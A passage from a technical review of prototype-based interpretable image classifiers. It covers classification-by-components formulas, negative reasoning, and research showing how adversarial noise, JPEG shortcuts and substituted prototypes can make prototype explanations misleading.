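To find the parts, they first apply non-negative matrix factorisation to the features of a class's training images. This technique rebuilds data only by adding components, which tends to produce recognisable parts. They then scale the parts so that their sum comes as close as possible to v. The sum still misses some of v, so they distribute the remainder among the parts while changing each part's heat map as little as possible.

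The remainder matters for accuracy. On ImageNet, with a ResNet34 backbone and three parts per class, accuracy was 16.4% before this last step and 75.1% after it, the same as the original network's. With ten parts per class, accuracy before the last step was still only 28.4%. A vision transformer did better, with 50.8% before and 76.3% after.

Any three vectors that add up to v would give the right score, so an exact sum is no evidence that the network distinguishes heads from wings. For ResNet34, most of the ability to tell classes apart was in the remainder. Yet the method is designed to keep the heat maps similar when it adds the remainder, so a reader sees much the same pictures for the parts without it, which mostly fail to tell classes apart, as for the parts with it, which succeed.

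The final parts correspond to body parts more reliably than earlier prototypes do. On CUB with the same backbone, 62.3% of the final parts fell on the same body part across photographs, compared with 15.1% for ProtoPNet. A reader can therefore often say which part of the bird added to the score, but what the network recognised in that part remains unknown.

### Readable rules on frozen features

Two papers from 2026 also keep the backbone frozen, without further training, and make the last stage much simpler. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) describes the interpretability of prototype models as deceiving, because nothing forces the models' measure of similarity to agree with human judgements of similarity. Its network doesn't use prototypes. A small trainable network converts the features of DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model, into new ones. An optimisation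 procedure then selects 50 of these and assigns exactly five to each class. For each class, the assigned features have a weight of 1 and all others 0, so the uneven weights of PIP-Net cannot occur.

This makes some comparisons very short. Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five features, so the choice between them depends only on the fifth feature of each. For Brewer's blackbird, the heat map of that feature highlights the beak, which ornithologists also use to identify the species. The reported accuracy is higher than that of a plain linear classifier on the same frozen backbone, so a simple head can still be accurate. But the small network in the middle is another learned step without an explanation, and a heat map over the beak does not show whether its length, shape or colour mattered.

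*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (Vasilakakis and Iakovidis, 2026) expresses the last stage in words. Its system divides each image of the inside of the digestive tract into 196 patches, compares every patch with prototypes of normal and abnormal tissue, and describes each similarity as low, medium or high. A rule might label a patch abnormal if it has high similarity to one abnormal prototype and low similarity to one normal prototype. The system labels the whole image abnormal if at least half of its patches are.

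On a dataset of images from swallowable cameras, 35 rules with at most six conditions each reproduced all of the underlying classifier's decisions. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random abnormal image above a random normal one. With a backbone trained on images of the digestive tract, the rules reached 0.80, against 0.83 for two standard classifiers using the same features. On a second dataset, the rules and the standard classifiers all reached 0.99.

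When the backbone was trained on everyday photographs instead, the rules' score on the second dataset fell to 0.94, while the better of the two standard classifiers stayed at 0.99. The rules had the same form in both cases, so a reader could not have told from their wording that one set relied on worse features. A doctor can look at the real tissue behind a condition such as "high similarity to abnormal prototype 6", but still has to guess which property of the tissue the backbone detected. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis leave testing the rules with clinicians to future work.

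## A final layer built to be read as probabilities

Classification by components (CBC) gives each class a probability, whereas ProtoPNet and PIP-Net add up points without an upper limit. *Classification-by-Components* (Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version. Saralajew and colleagues revised it in 2024, in the same paper that calls deep prototype networks partially interpretable. In both versions, the absence of something from the image can also count as evidence for a class.

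### The 2019 version

The method follows the psychologist Irving Biederman's theory that people recognise an object by breaking it down into simple generic parts. The network learns such parts, called components. A component works like a prototype but belongs to no class, so the network can use the same one to recognise both crows and ravens.

A handwritten digit 1, for example, always has a vertical bar and never has a curved stroke. It may or may not have a serif or a stroke at the bottom, so neither is evidence for or against a 1. To cover these three cases, the head stores three probabilities that add up to 1 for each class c and component k. r⁺ is the probability that the component matters and must be present (positive reasoning), r⁻ is the probability that it matters and must be absent (negative reasoning), and the third is the probability that it doesn't matter.

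A probability tree combines these numbers with the image. For a given class, the first branching picks a component, with equal chances for all. The second settles whether the component is important for the class, and the third whether the class requires it to be present or absent. The last settles whether the network detects it in the image. The detection probability d lies between 0 and 1 and measures how similar the image, or its best-matching part, is to the component. A path through the tree ends in agreement if the component must be present and the network detects it, or if it must be absent and the network doesn't. The output for the class is the probability of agreement among the important components:

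p_c = Σₖ [r⁺ₖ dₖ + r⁻ₖ (1 − dₖ)] / Σₖ [r⁺ₖ + r⁻ₖ]

To test whether a network would use negative reasoning, Saralajew and colleagues gave it fewer components than classes. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a network with ten components nearly always learned one typical image per digit. With nine, it had to recognise one digit that had no component of its own. In the example they show, this was the 1, which the network recognised mainly because it did not look like an 8. Both networks had a small backbone and reached about 99.3% accuracy.

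### Certainty from almost no evidence

The division in the formula causes a problem, because multiplying all the reasoning probabilities of a class by the same factor never changes its output. Suppose a class relies on two components, one with r⁺ = 0.9 and the other with r⁻ = 0.6, and the network detects them with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. The output is (0.72 + 0.42) / 1.5 = 0.76. If both reasoning probabilities are a hundred times smaller, the output is 0.0114 / 0.015, which is again 0.76.

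In the extreme case, a single component has r⁺ = 0.009 and all the others are irrelevant. If the network fully detects that component, the class gets a probability of 0.009 / 0.009 = 1, even though the component has a 99.1% probability of being irrelevant.

According to Saralajew and colleagues, this also makes training harder, because many different settings give the same ideal output and training often ends in a bad one. They trained a 2019-style network with 20 components and no backbone on MNIST. It learned several identical zeros but no component for 4, 5, 8 or 9, and it more or less guessed among those four digits. Its accuracy was about 70%, the score expected from recognising the other six digits perfectly and guessing among these four.

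The revised version was more accurate in most of the digit experiments, but sometimes only slightly. With the tangent distance, which ignores small distortions such as slight rotations, the original version reached 95.0% accuracy and the revised one 95.9%. So the flaw does not always reduce accuracy much, but even then it makes the probabilities misleading.

### The revised formula

The 2024 version no longer asks whether a component is important. Each class instead distributes a total weight of 1 among the components, and an irrelevant component gets a weight of 0. The output for class c and image x is

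p_c(x) = Σₖ [r_ck dₖ + (1 − r_ck)(1 − dₖ)] b_ck

Here dₖ is the probability that the network detects component k in the image, r_ck is the probability that class c requires the component to be present, and 1 − r_ck is the probability that the class requires it to be absent. The weight b_ck is the component's share of the total for that class.

One of the paper's examples is the vermilion flycatcher, a small red bird that resembles the cardinal. The network counts a pointed beak as evidence for the flycatcher, and also counts the absence of the cardinal's broad beak. With invented numbers, let the flycatcher have r = (0.9, 0.1) and b = (0.6, 0.4) for the pointed and the broad beak, and let the detection probabilities be d = (0.8, 0.3). The calculation is then:

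| Component | Present, as required | Absent, as required | Contribution | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointed beak | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.012 | 0.444 | 0.6 |
| Broad beak | 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.012 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252 | 0.264 | 0.4 |

The output for the flycatcher is 0.444 + 0.264 = 0.708. The pointed beak contributes 63% of this. The broad beak contributes the other 37%, almost entirely through its absence. The reader can also see the evidence against the flycatcher, which is the amount by which each contribution falls short of its maximum, 0.156 for the pointed beak and 0.136 for the broad beak.

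If the cardinal has the opposite requirements, r = (0.1, 0.9), and weights b = (0.4, 0.6), its output is 0.308, and the network predicts a flycatcher. The flycatcher's output of 0.708 is the probability that a component, drawn at random according to the flycatcher's weights, agrees with the photograph. It is not the probability that the bird is a flycatcher, because the formula does not require the outputs of different classes to add up to 1. These two add up to 1.016, and a third species could have an output higher than 0.708.

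A class now reaches an output of 1 only if every component with nonzero weight is, with complete certainty, either required and detected or unwanted and not detected. If every requirement is undecided (r = 0.5), the output is 0.5 for every image.

The 2019 formula can compute anything the revised head can, because setting r⁺ = r·b and r⁻ = (1 − r)·b makes its denominator 1 and gives the same output. The revision removes the infinitely many rescaled copies of the same classifier that the 2019 formula allowed, so the numbers a reader sees are the ones that determine the output.

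It also fixes part of the problem with PIP-Net's weights. Each species' weights now sum to 1, so the blue jay cannot have larger weights overall than the green jay. The weights within a species can still be very uneven, so a weak match can count for more than a strong one. For example, a required component with a similarity of 0.6 and a weight of 0.5 adds 0.30, while one with a similarity of 0.95 and a weight of 0.1 adds 0.095. The reader can now at least see each component's share of the total weight.

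### Absence as evidence

Saralajew and colleagues justify negative reasoning with a thought experiment. Two similar species share several features, say four, and species A also has an eye stripe that B lacks. Suppose only features that are present can count as evidence for a class, and all its features count equally. A photograph of A contains all five of A's features and all four of B's, so both classes score 1. If B can also require the stripe to be absent, each species has five requirements. A photograph of A then meets five of A's and four of B's, and a photograph of B does the reverse.

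ProtoPNet's negative weights work differently, in that they lower a class's score when the wrong part is present but don't raise it when that part is absent. For example, if a raven-beak prototype has a weight of −0.5 for "crow", an activation of 4 lowers the crow's score by 2 points, and an activation near zero hardly changes it.

Multiplying out the CBC formula brings the two methods closer together. Each component contributes its detection probability times (2r − 1)b, plus a fixed amount (1 − r)b. For the flycatcher, this gives

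0.42 + 0.48 × 0.8 − 0.32 × 0.3 = 0.708

The broad beak does have a negative weight here, −0.32. The credit for its absence is included in the constant 0.42, which is added to the class's score at the start and partly cancelled if the beak is present. ProtoPNet's final layer has no constant. The constant affects the prediction only if it differs between classes, and in this example the cardinal's is also 0.42. So a final layer with negative weights and no constant would choose the same species, but its scores would have no fixed upper limit.

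Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, found the same arrangement in ordinary image classifiers that nobody had designed to use it. A unit responds to a feature's absence if it has a negative connection to whatever detects the feature and a positive input from elsewhere. To test for this, they took the 100 images that most strongly activated each unit in a network's last layers and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. In ResNet-50, random patches lowered the average activation from 0.18 to 0.16, while patches chosen because they activated the unit least lowered it to 0.03. Some units that respond to one dog breed also seemed to respond to the absence of a similar breed's features, as in the thought experiment.

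These results matter for prototype networks in general, because the backbone can already contain units that respond to absences. A component that is labelled "present" in the head may therefore partly represent something missing, and a reader could not tell this from the labels "present" and "absent".

Explicit negative reasoning makes it easier to find biases that depend on a feature's absence. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it. They trained a second classifier to ignore the patch when predicting "benign". It still recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when a patch was next to them, apparently because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising both uses of the patch raised this to 43%. In a CBC head, a component for the patch would appear in the list for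 "malignant" as something that must be absent. Saralajew and colleagues found a comparable case in their bird network, which used the absence of water in the background as evidence for a cardinal.

Another difficulty is that the formula treats a feature the network fails to detect as missing, even if it is only out of sight. If a cardinal turns its head away and the detection probability of the broad beak drops from 0.3 to 0, the flycatcher's output rises from 0.708 to 0.804. If the network detects neither beak, the flycatcher's output is still 0.42, whereas PIP-Net could abstain.

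Negative evidence can also dominate a prediction. The survey *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) describes this risk in NP-ProtoPNet, Singh and Yow's variant of ProtoPNet that treats positive and negative reasoning as equally important. The network may have strong evidence that an image doesn't look like classes A, B or C but only weak evidence that it looks like D, and the negative scores then decide the prediction.

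The 2019 version of CBC went much further in this direction on ImageNet. Of its 5,000 components, an average class had about 5 with a positive reasoning probability above 0.75 and about 2,782 with a negative one above 0.75. Those five or so had at most about 0.25% of the total weight. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that the absences sorted images roughly and the few positive components made the finer distinctions. A complete explanation of one prediction would therefore have to list thousands of components absent from the image. The network's top-five accuracy, the share of images whose correct class was among its five best guesses, was 82.4%, about the same as that of AlexNet, a network from 2012.

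### Accuracy on photographs

To test the revised head on photographs, Saralajew and colleagues kept PIP-Net's ConvNeXt-Tiny backbone and its pretraining and replaced only the head. Each of the backbone's 768 output channels became a component. The training error for the new head has a single term, which asks for the correct class to lead every other class by at least 0.025. There is no term that pulls components towards training images. These are the accuracies, in percent, on CUB, Stanford Cars and the cat-and-dog dataset:

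| Head | CUB | Cars | Pets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 |
| CBC | 87.8 | 93.0 | 93.9 |
| CBC, positive reasoning only | 28.6 | 25.3 | 69.5 |

The full CBC head was also more accurate than two other recent prototype networks, ProtoPool and ProtoViT, on all three datasets. The researchers conclude from the bottom row that negative reasoning explains the gain over PIP-Net.

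That conclusion is too strong, because PIP-Net also has no negative reasoning and still reaches 84.3% on CUB. The main difference is that the positive-only version requires the weights for each class to add up to 1. Negative reasoning may be essential only under this constraint.

The thought experiment suggests how PIP-Net can classify correctly without negative reasoning. With free weights, each feature of species A can count 1 point for A, and each feature of species B can count 1.1 points for B. A photograph of A then gives A 5 points and B 4.4, and a photograph of B gives A 4 points and B 4.4, so both predictions are correct. PIP-Net's uneven weights may therefore partly replace the negative reasoning in CBC, but it is harder for a reader to see why the weights are uneven.

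Training may be another reason for the collapse. Nauta and colleagues warn that when all class scores are small, a softmax turns them into nearly equal probabilities, which hinders training. If the weights add up to 1, no class can score more than 1. PIP-Net's training formula converts a score of 1 into 0.69. With 200 species, the softmax then gives even a perfectly recognised bird a probability of at most 1.0%, compared with 0.5% for a blind guess. If the positive-only version kept this training procedure, it had little chance of learning well.

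The digit experiments support this explanation. Without a backbone, the full CBC head reached 87.4% and a positive-only head 77.3%, but the two were trained with different error functions, so the ten-point gap may not be due to negative reasoning. Saralajew and colleagues also trained both kinds of head with the same error function, one designed for robustness, in ten pairs of experiments with different distances and settings. The full head did better in five pairs and worse in the other five, with differences ranging from 2.0 points in its favour to 0.7 points against it. This result may not hold for birds, because each component in these experiments was a whole digit, so the classes had less need to share components than two bird species that differ in one stripe.

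The results with an older backbone, ResNet-50, also fit the claim poorly. The researchers report that this network, with 2,000 components, rarely used negative reasoning. Yet it beat PIP-Net with the same backbone by 1.3 points on CUB, 6.2 on Cars and 1.6 on Pets. The gain on Cars was larger than with ConvNeXt-Tiny, which used negative reasoning more. The researchers reply that absences often contribute small amounts that still matter for the prediction, and they consider the ResNet-50 version less reliable because it lacks these contributions. Training PIP-Net's own head with CBC's training error would help separate the two effects.

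The head produced readable comparisons. Given a photograph of a fish crow, the network used one component, smooth throat feathers, as evidence for the crow and against the raven. It also counted the absence of a hooked beak and of large clawed feet as evidence for the crow. A birdwatcher might name these differences, but the same explanation also used components that nobody could name.

### The price on handwritten digits

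Running a CBC head directly on pixels, without a backbone, shows what it can do when no opaque layers come before it. In one experiment, Saralajew and colleagues gave the network components of 7 by 7 pixels and let it learn two sets of requirements per digit. For the digit 7, it learned one set for the American form and another for the European form. The American 7 requires a corner at the upper right and the absence of two round shapes that would suggest a 9. The European 7 requires the crossbar.

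The main comparison used components the size of the whole image. With 20 of them, CBC reached 87.4% accuracy on MNIST, and an RBF network, whose weights can take any value, reached 92.2%. GLVQ, a modern version of LVQ that classifies by the nearest prototype, reached 80.5%. CBC therefore closed more than half of the gap between GLVQ and the RBF network. With the tangent distance, CBC came closer to the RBF network, reaching 95.9% while the RBF network reached 97.8%.

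At least on digits, however, some of the 4.8-point gap comes from how the researchers trained the head rather than from its readability. A CBC network trained with the robustness error, and with a single shared setting for how fast similarity falls with distance, reached 92.5%. The RBF network with the same shared setting reached 91.9%.

### A guarantee against small changes

Readable probabilities can show how a manipulated image fools a network. In 2019, Saralajew and colleagues altered a handwritten 4 too slightly for people to notice. Their network recognised a 4 by a corner on the left and the absence of strokes at the top and bottom. It recognised a 9 in much the same way, except that a 9 needs the top stroke. The attack brightened a few pixels at the top, which lowered the output for 4 and raised the output for 9.

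For the revised version, Saralajew and colleagues prove that such an attack must have a minimum size. The proof starts from the fact that moving an image by some distance changes its distance from each component by at most that amount. Similarity in this version falls exponentially with distance, as exp(−distance/σ), so the attack can multiply or divide each detection probability by at most e^z, where z is the size of the attack divided by σ.

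The proof then assumes the worst for every component at once. Whatever supports the correct class becomes as weak as possible, and whatever supports the rival becomes as strong as possible. For the flycatcher and the cardinal, the lead of 0.40 can shrink at most to

0.75 e^(−z) − 0.35 e^z

This expression falls steadily as z grows and reaches zero at z = 0.38, so no attack smaller than 0.38σ can make the cardinal overtake the flycatcher. With more classes, the network repeats the calculation for each rival, and the smallest result is the guarantee for that image. Because the guarantee is a formula, the network can also be trained to increase it, which is the purpose of the robustness error in the digit experiments.

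The guarantee is measured by certified accuracy, the share of MNIST images that a network classifies correctly and that no attack of size 1 can make it misclassify. An attack of this size could turn one pixel from black to white, or change every pixel by about 3.6% of the full range. Certified accuracy was 15.2% for the CBC network with robustness training and 32.3% for GLVQ. Under actual attacks of the same size, CBC did better than GLVQ, classifying 62.8% of the images correctly compared with 59.6%.

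A network's true robustness lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. For CBC that range is very wide, because the proof allows for combinations of changes that no single attack could produce. These networks also used squared distances, which require a further rough estimate in the proof. With plain distances, CBC's certified accuracy was 35.0% against 32.4% for GLVQ, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 83.7%. A low certified accuracy is poor evidence that a network is fragile. With squared distances and no robustness training, CBC networks had a certified accuracy of only 0.2%, but they withstood the attacks best of the three, at 68.1%.

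If a backbone precedes the head, the proof applies only to changes in the latent space. An attacker changes pixels, and the backbone may turn a tiny pixel change into a large change in the latent patches. If it can magnify a change a hundredfold, a guarantee of 0.38 in the latent space shrinks to 0.0038 in the image. For most deep networks, nobody knows a useful limit on this magnification.

Even in the latent space, the proof doesn't directly cover the network that reached 87.8% on CUB. The proof assumes a similarity that falls exponentially with distance, but that network uses PIP-Net's softmax similarity. The researchers tried exponential similarities on top of a deep backbone but could not train such networks reliably.

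## The case that prototype explanations mislead

Sceptics hold that similar-looking patches are weak evidence of how a network reached its decision. The backbone can place two nearly identical images far apart in the latent space and two very different ones close together, so a viewer who sees two patches showing red heads may wrongly assume that the network matched them on that feature.

Misleading prototype pictures can do harm because users have been told that they show the network's actual computation. Baniecki and Biecek (2025) argue in *Birds look like cars* that prototype-based networks offer no stronger guarantee of correctness than black boxes and may give users a false sense of security.

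### The condition the pictures have to meet

In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues stated that ProtoPNet's explanations work only if the network scores two image patches as similar exactly when a person would find them similar. They compare this to people explaining a classification to each other, where pointing at two beaks helps only if both people find the beaks similar for the same reasons. If the network's similarity scores depend on something else, users would have to interpret the latent vectors, which nobody can do.

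The network should rate two patches as similar if and only if a person sees a likeness between them. A mismatch in either direction is a semantic gap.

Read strictly, the condition is too demanding, since a single exception refutes it and even two birdwatchers would probably fail it. How often and how badly a network fails matters more. In another respect the condition is too lenient, because a network and a person can agree for different reasons. If every hooked beak in a set of photographs is also dark, a network that matches dark patches would agree on every pair with a person who matches hooked shapes.

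### A head prototype that matches a stomach

To test the first direction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained three ProtoPNets on CUB, with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 as backbones. They took photographs that the networks classified correctly and picked a strongly activated prototype that the network had found in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. Then they searched for a small change to the pixels that would move the match somewhere else. The search maximised

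average similarity at the new place − average similarity at the old place

The search could change only the patches involved, and each pixel value by at most 8/255, about 3% of the full range. It targeted the explanation using projected gradient descent, with 40 steps of 2/255 each. Attackers normally use this technique to make a network misclassify an image.

People could not see the noise, but in one example it made the network match the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity score than it had previously given the head. The scores in the altered photographs were unusually high for these networks. Every altered photograph still received the correct class, so checking only the predictions would not have revealed the problem.

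The researchers also tested the attack on 200 random photographs. For each one, they tried to move the five most activated prototypes and counted a success if at least one moved. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. The rate for a single prototype may be lower, but a user who sees one absurd match among five has reason to doubt the rest.

The experiment proves that noise people cannot see can determine a latent similarity, but it provides little evidence about ordinary photographs, which do not contain this kind of noise. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce an example in which ProtoTree gave an ordinary bird photograph similarities of 0.960 to 0.993 to prototypes that may not look at all similar to a person. They consider the gap between latent and visual similarity unresolved.

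### Compressed photographs

The second experiment used JPEG compression and needed no attacker. JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding detail, and it leaves traces that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues drew 100 of the 200 CUB species at random, compressed all the photographs of those species to 20% quality, and trained three new ProtoPNets on the compressed and uncompressed photographs together. A similar difference between classes could arise by accident if their photographs came from different sources.

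They then showed the networks test photographs of the compressed species, with and without compression. The two versions look almost the same to a person, but the similarity to the most activated prototype dropped sharply without compression. For three photographs, the researchers also plotted the 75 highest similarities. Both the scores and the ranking changed, so the networks relied on different prototypes for the two versions.

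Accuracy fell too. These are the figures, in percent, for the full test set:

| Backbone | Compressed as in training | No compression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

The photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both tests, so the entire loss comes from the species whose photographs were compressed. These make up about half of the test set, so accuracy on them must have fallen by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points. With compression, the networks did better than ProtoPNets trained on the untouched photographs, whose accuracy was between 75.8% and 79.6%. Presumably the compression traces revealed which half of the species a bird belonged to.

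None of this was visible in the explanations, which showed a part of one bird beside a part of another. A user can find and remove a prototype that shows a coloured square, as participants in the Proto-RSet study did, but compression traces are hard to see in a picture of a wing. This makes the JPEG experiment stronger evidence against the explanations than the noise experiment. The researchers planted the link between compression and species, so the result shows what a prototype network's explanations can miss when its data has such a flaw, but not how common such flaws are.

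Hoffmann and colleagues present their work as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They worry more about medical images, where a doctor might hope to learn about a disease from the network's prototypes, than about birds, where people easily spot an absurd match.

### Birds explained by cars

Baniecki and Biecek tested ProtoViT, a newer network with a vision transformer backbone. Each prototype consists of up to four small patches. The network adds their cosine similarities, which depend on the angle between two vectors, so a perfect match scores 4. Like ProtoPNet, ProtoViT uses prototype projection.

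The researchers first trained ProtoViT to recognise the birds in CUB. Then they replaced every prototype with the most similar part of any photograph in Stanford Cars and adjusted the last layer to the new prototypes. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of 13 bird species that are not in CUB. The accuracies on CUB, in percent, were:

| Backbone | Original prototypes | Other bird species | Cars |
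| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

With the best backbone, the network still classified about 86% of the birds correctly by comparing them with cars. Cars worked as well for this as the unfamiliar birds did. Without adjustment of the last layer, accuracy fell further as the researchers replaced more prototypes.

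The explanations look absurd, though a viewer can find some sense in them. In one, the strongest evidence for a least auklet was the similarity between the bird's eye and a car's headlight, which scored 3.23 out of 4. Other prototypes seemed to match black wings with black car doors, or the blue of a lazuli bunting with blue paint. Baniecki and Biecek warn that these interpretations are also guesses. Viewers look for a shared feature and usually find one, including when both pictures show birds.

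Prototype projection ties each prototype to a real patch, but the result shows that this doesn't guarantee the patch looks like whatever matches it. High accuracy isn't evidence of a resemblance either. This is plausibly because 2,000 similarities determine an image's position in the latent space, much as distances to enough landmarks determine a position on a map. Almost any prototypes would then work, if the last layer can learn which combination of similarities belongs to which species.

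The manipulation does not show that an untampered ProtoViT confuses eyes with headlights. Ordinary projection takes patches only from training photographs of the prototype's own species, but here someone with full access to the network replaced those patches. The backbone had also been trained on birds after its general pretraining, so how it represents car parts is weak evidence of how it represents bird parts. The manipulation cannot work on PIP-Net, which has no projection step.

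An attentive user who saw cars among the prototypes would at least suspect a problem. But Baniecki and Biecek also found that someone who interferes with a network's training can change its predictions without the explanations showing why.

### A clear zero with the wrong weight

Networks that draw their prototypes with a decoder have a related problem. *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu, 2025) extended the earlier whole-image design by stacking four prototype layers, each working on the distances computed by the one before. The network classified 98.05% of the MNIST test digits correctly. The decoded prototypes were clear digits in the first layer, blurred in the second, and almost impossible to tell apart in the third and fourth, although the network relied on the fourth layer to classify.

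In another experiment, a network only had to separate zeros from all other digits. The researchers copied the four prototypes from its deepest layer into a network with a single prototype layer and trained the remaining parts, reaching 99.83% accuracy. One of the prototypes decoded to a clear 0, but when the researchers converted its weights into shares, 66% went to the class "other digits". The twelve test images closest to this prototype were all zeros, and the network classified them all correctly.

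With two classes, a 50% share would be neutral, so the prototype leans only moderately towards the wrong class. The other three prototypes presumably outweighed it for those twelve images. A user who can see the weights would notice the contradiction, but someone who sees only the drawings would think this prototype helps the network recognise zeros. The risk is smaller in ProtoPNet, where each prototype starts with a positive weight for its own class and negative weights for the others.

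García-Cuesta and colleagues got a result consistent with the one for cars when they used random vectors as prototypes for the ten digits and kept them fixed during training. Accuracy was comparable, and the decoded pictures were still sharp. The encoder and decoder can apparently arrange digits around whatever points they are given, so a recognisable picture does not show that the network learned anything meaningful in setting its prototypes.

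### "Every deep network can be fooled"

Crafted noise fools deep networks in general, so one could object that the match on the stomach reveals no special weakness of prototypes. Hoffmann and colleagues grant that both kinds of noise are known weak spots, and they do not find the result of their first experiment very surprising, but they consider it new that the noise corrupts an explanation.

The reply answers anyone who uses these experiments to argue for an ordinary network with post-hoc explanations, since attackers can manipulate those explanations too. Baniecki and Biecek note that researchers have studied such attacks more extensively. But the reply does not support the claim that prototypes make a network's reasoning visible. The similarities were supposed to be the advantage over a black box, yet they depend on the same opaque features as the rest of the network. The reply also does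 not apply to the JPEG experiment, in which the networks learned a misleading cue during normal training.

### Making the matches more stable

Developers can make such attacks harder by adding crafted noise to the training images, a method called adversarial training. Hoffmann and colleagues tried it with two backbones:

| | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success, ordinary training | 99.5% | 93.0% |
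| Attack success, adversarial training | 34.0% | 27.0% |
| Accuracy, ordinary training | 75.8% | 79.6% |
| Accuracy, adversarial training | 56.3% | 58.8% |

The attack still worked on about three photographs in ten, and accuracy fell by about 20 points.

Adversarial training does not always reduce performance this much. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) applied a more recent form of it to AudioProtoPNet, which identifies birds by comparing spectrograms (pictures of sound) with prototypes. The researchers attacked the network with noise designed to make a recording match a chosen prototype. At one noise level, adversarial training raised a combined robustness score from 0.27 to 0.65. Mean average precision on unaltered recordings also rose, from 0.38 to 0.42. One likely reason is that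 the training recordings mostly featured single birds at close range, while the test recordings came from fixed microphones that picked up background noise and overlapping calls. Training with distorted sounds may have prepared the network for this difference. CUB's training and test photographs differ much less, so the same benefit is unlikely there.

To address the JPEG problem, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed each training photograph with a probability of one half, regardless of species. Accuracy on the original test photographs fell by at most 1.9 points. In the three photographs they had examined before, the similarities became much less erratic, though compression still affected them somewhat. This remedy narrows the semantic gap a little by removing one wrong reason for a match, since compression no longer helps the network predict the species. But it only works for misleading cues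 the developer has thought of.

Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, prove that if the backbone magnifies changes by at most a factor L, a guarantee of size ε in the latent space becomes one of size ε/L in the image. To keep L small, they add random noise to each training image and penalise the backbone if the latent vector moves by more than L times the size of the noise.

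They combined this training with GLVQ, the modern version of LVQ. On MNIST, the network still classified about 53% of the digits correctly when an attacker could change every pixel by 20% of the full range. The same attack reduced the accuracy of all the networks without the new training to almost zero. The training worked less well on colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, the backbone exceeded the intended limit for 95% of the sampled pairs, so the formula gives no guarantee there. Accuracy on unaltered images also fell, from 79.2% to 76.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.4% to 67.2% on ten easy ImageNet categories. Khan and colleagues hold that a model should change its prediction only when the image has changed enough to change a person's mind. By that standard, they judge the robustness on colour photographs "still insufficient for true interpretability".

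Even perfect stability would meet only part of the condition that Hoffmann and colleagues set. It would keep two nearly identical images close together in the latent space, but patches that are close together there could still look different. A backbone that gives every image the same latent vector, though useless for classification, is perfectly stable and matches every stomach to every head. Khan and colleagues cite earlier work in which robust training produced features closer to those that people perceive, so adversarial training may also bring latent similarity closer to visual similarity. However, the prototype experiments described here measured only how hard the network was to fool.

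### Training for visible likeness

PIP-Net's pretraining, which assigns two mildly altered views of a patch to the same prototype, aims to close the gap itself. As evidence that this works, Nauta and colleagues measured purity. For each prototype, they took the ten patches in CUB that matched it best and checked how many contained the same body part. The averages on test photographs were:

| Network | ResNet | ConvNeXt |
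| --- | --- | --- |
| ProtoPNet | 0.46 | – |
| PIP-Net after pretraining only | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| PIP-Net after full training | 0.65 | 0.93 |

Part of the large gap in purity between 0.46 and 0.93 comes from the newer backbone. With ResNet, PIP-Net's advantage is 0.19. The pretraining that aligns the two views does not produce this advantage alone, since purity at that stage was lower than ProtoPNet's.

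Purity is also an imperfect measure of the semantic gap. Ten patches that all contain a beak count as pure even if the network matched them because of the sky behind the beak. Nauta and colleagues point out that a prototype for anything bright blue scores low, though people would understand it at once. Their results support the claim that PIP-Net narrows the semantic gap, but not the paper's stronger claim that it closes the gap.

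Later tests of PIP-Net gave mixed results. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) compared several designs under small image changes, such as those a camera might cause, and found that PIP-Net's prototypes were the most stable in both location and activation. Baniecki and Biecek, however, could not reproduce its ability to abstain from classifying unfamiliar images. The PIP-Nets they trained on skin lesions and bone X-rays classified about 65% of bird photographs instead of abstaining. The original tests of abstention used other datasets, so this result does not directly contradict them. But if a network detects enough evidence of a skin lesion or a bone in a bird photograph to classify it, its measure of similarity differs from human judgment.

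*Engram Memory Network* (2026) measures likeness more directly. It scores how similar each input looks to the prototype selected for it, using LPIPS and DISTS, two formulas designed to agree with human judgements of similarity. Across five datasets, its network scored 17% better on average than the best earlier one, ProtoPFormer. The paper acknowledges that human judges would be ideal and that the formulas are an imperfect substitute. Better scores mean that users see more convincing pairs of pictures, but they don't show whether the network matched the pictures because of their visible likeness. More convincing pairs also make users less likely to question this.

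## Whether the highlighted image region is what the network used

A viewer can judge whether the network matched similar-looking patches only if the boxes mark the pixels it compared. ProtoPNet and most of its successors draw these boxes without checking that they do. In tests from 2023, pixels outside a box could change the match, and deleting the highlighted pixels sometimes hardly affected it.

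### From 49 numbers to a box

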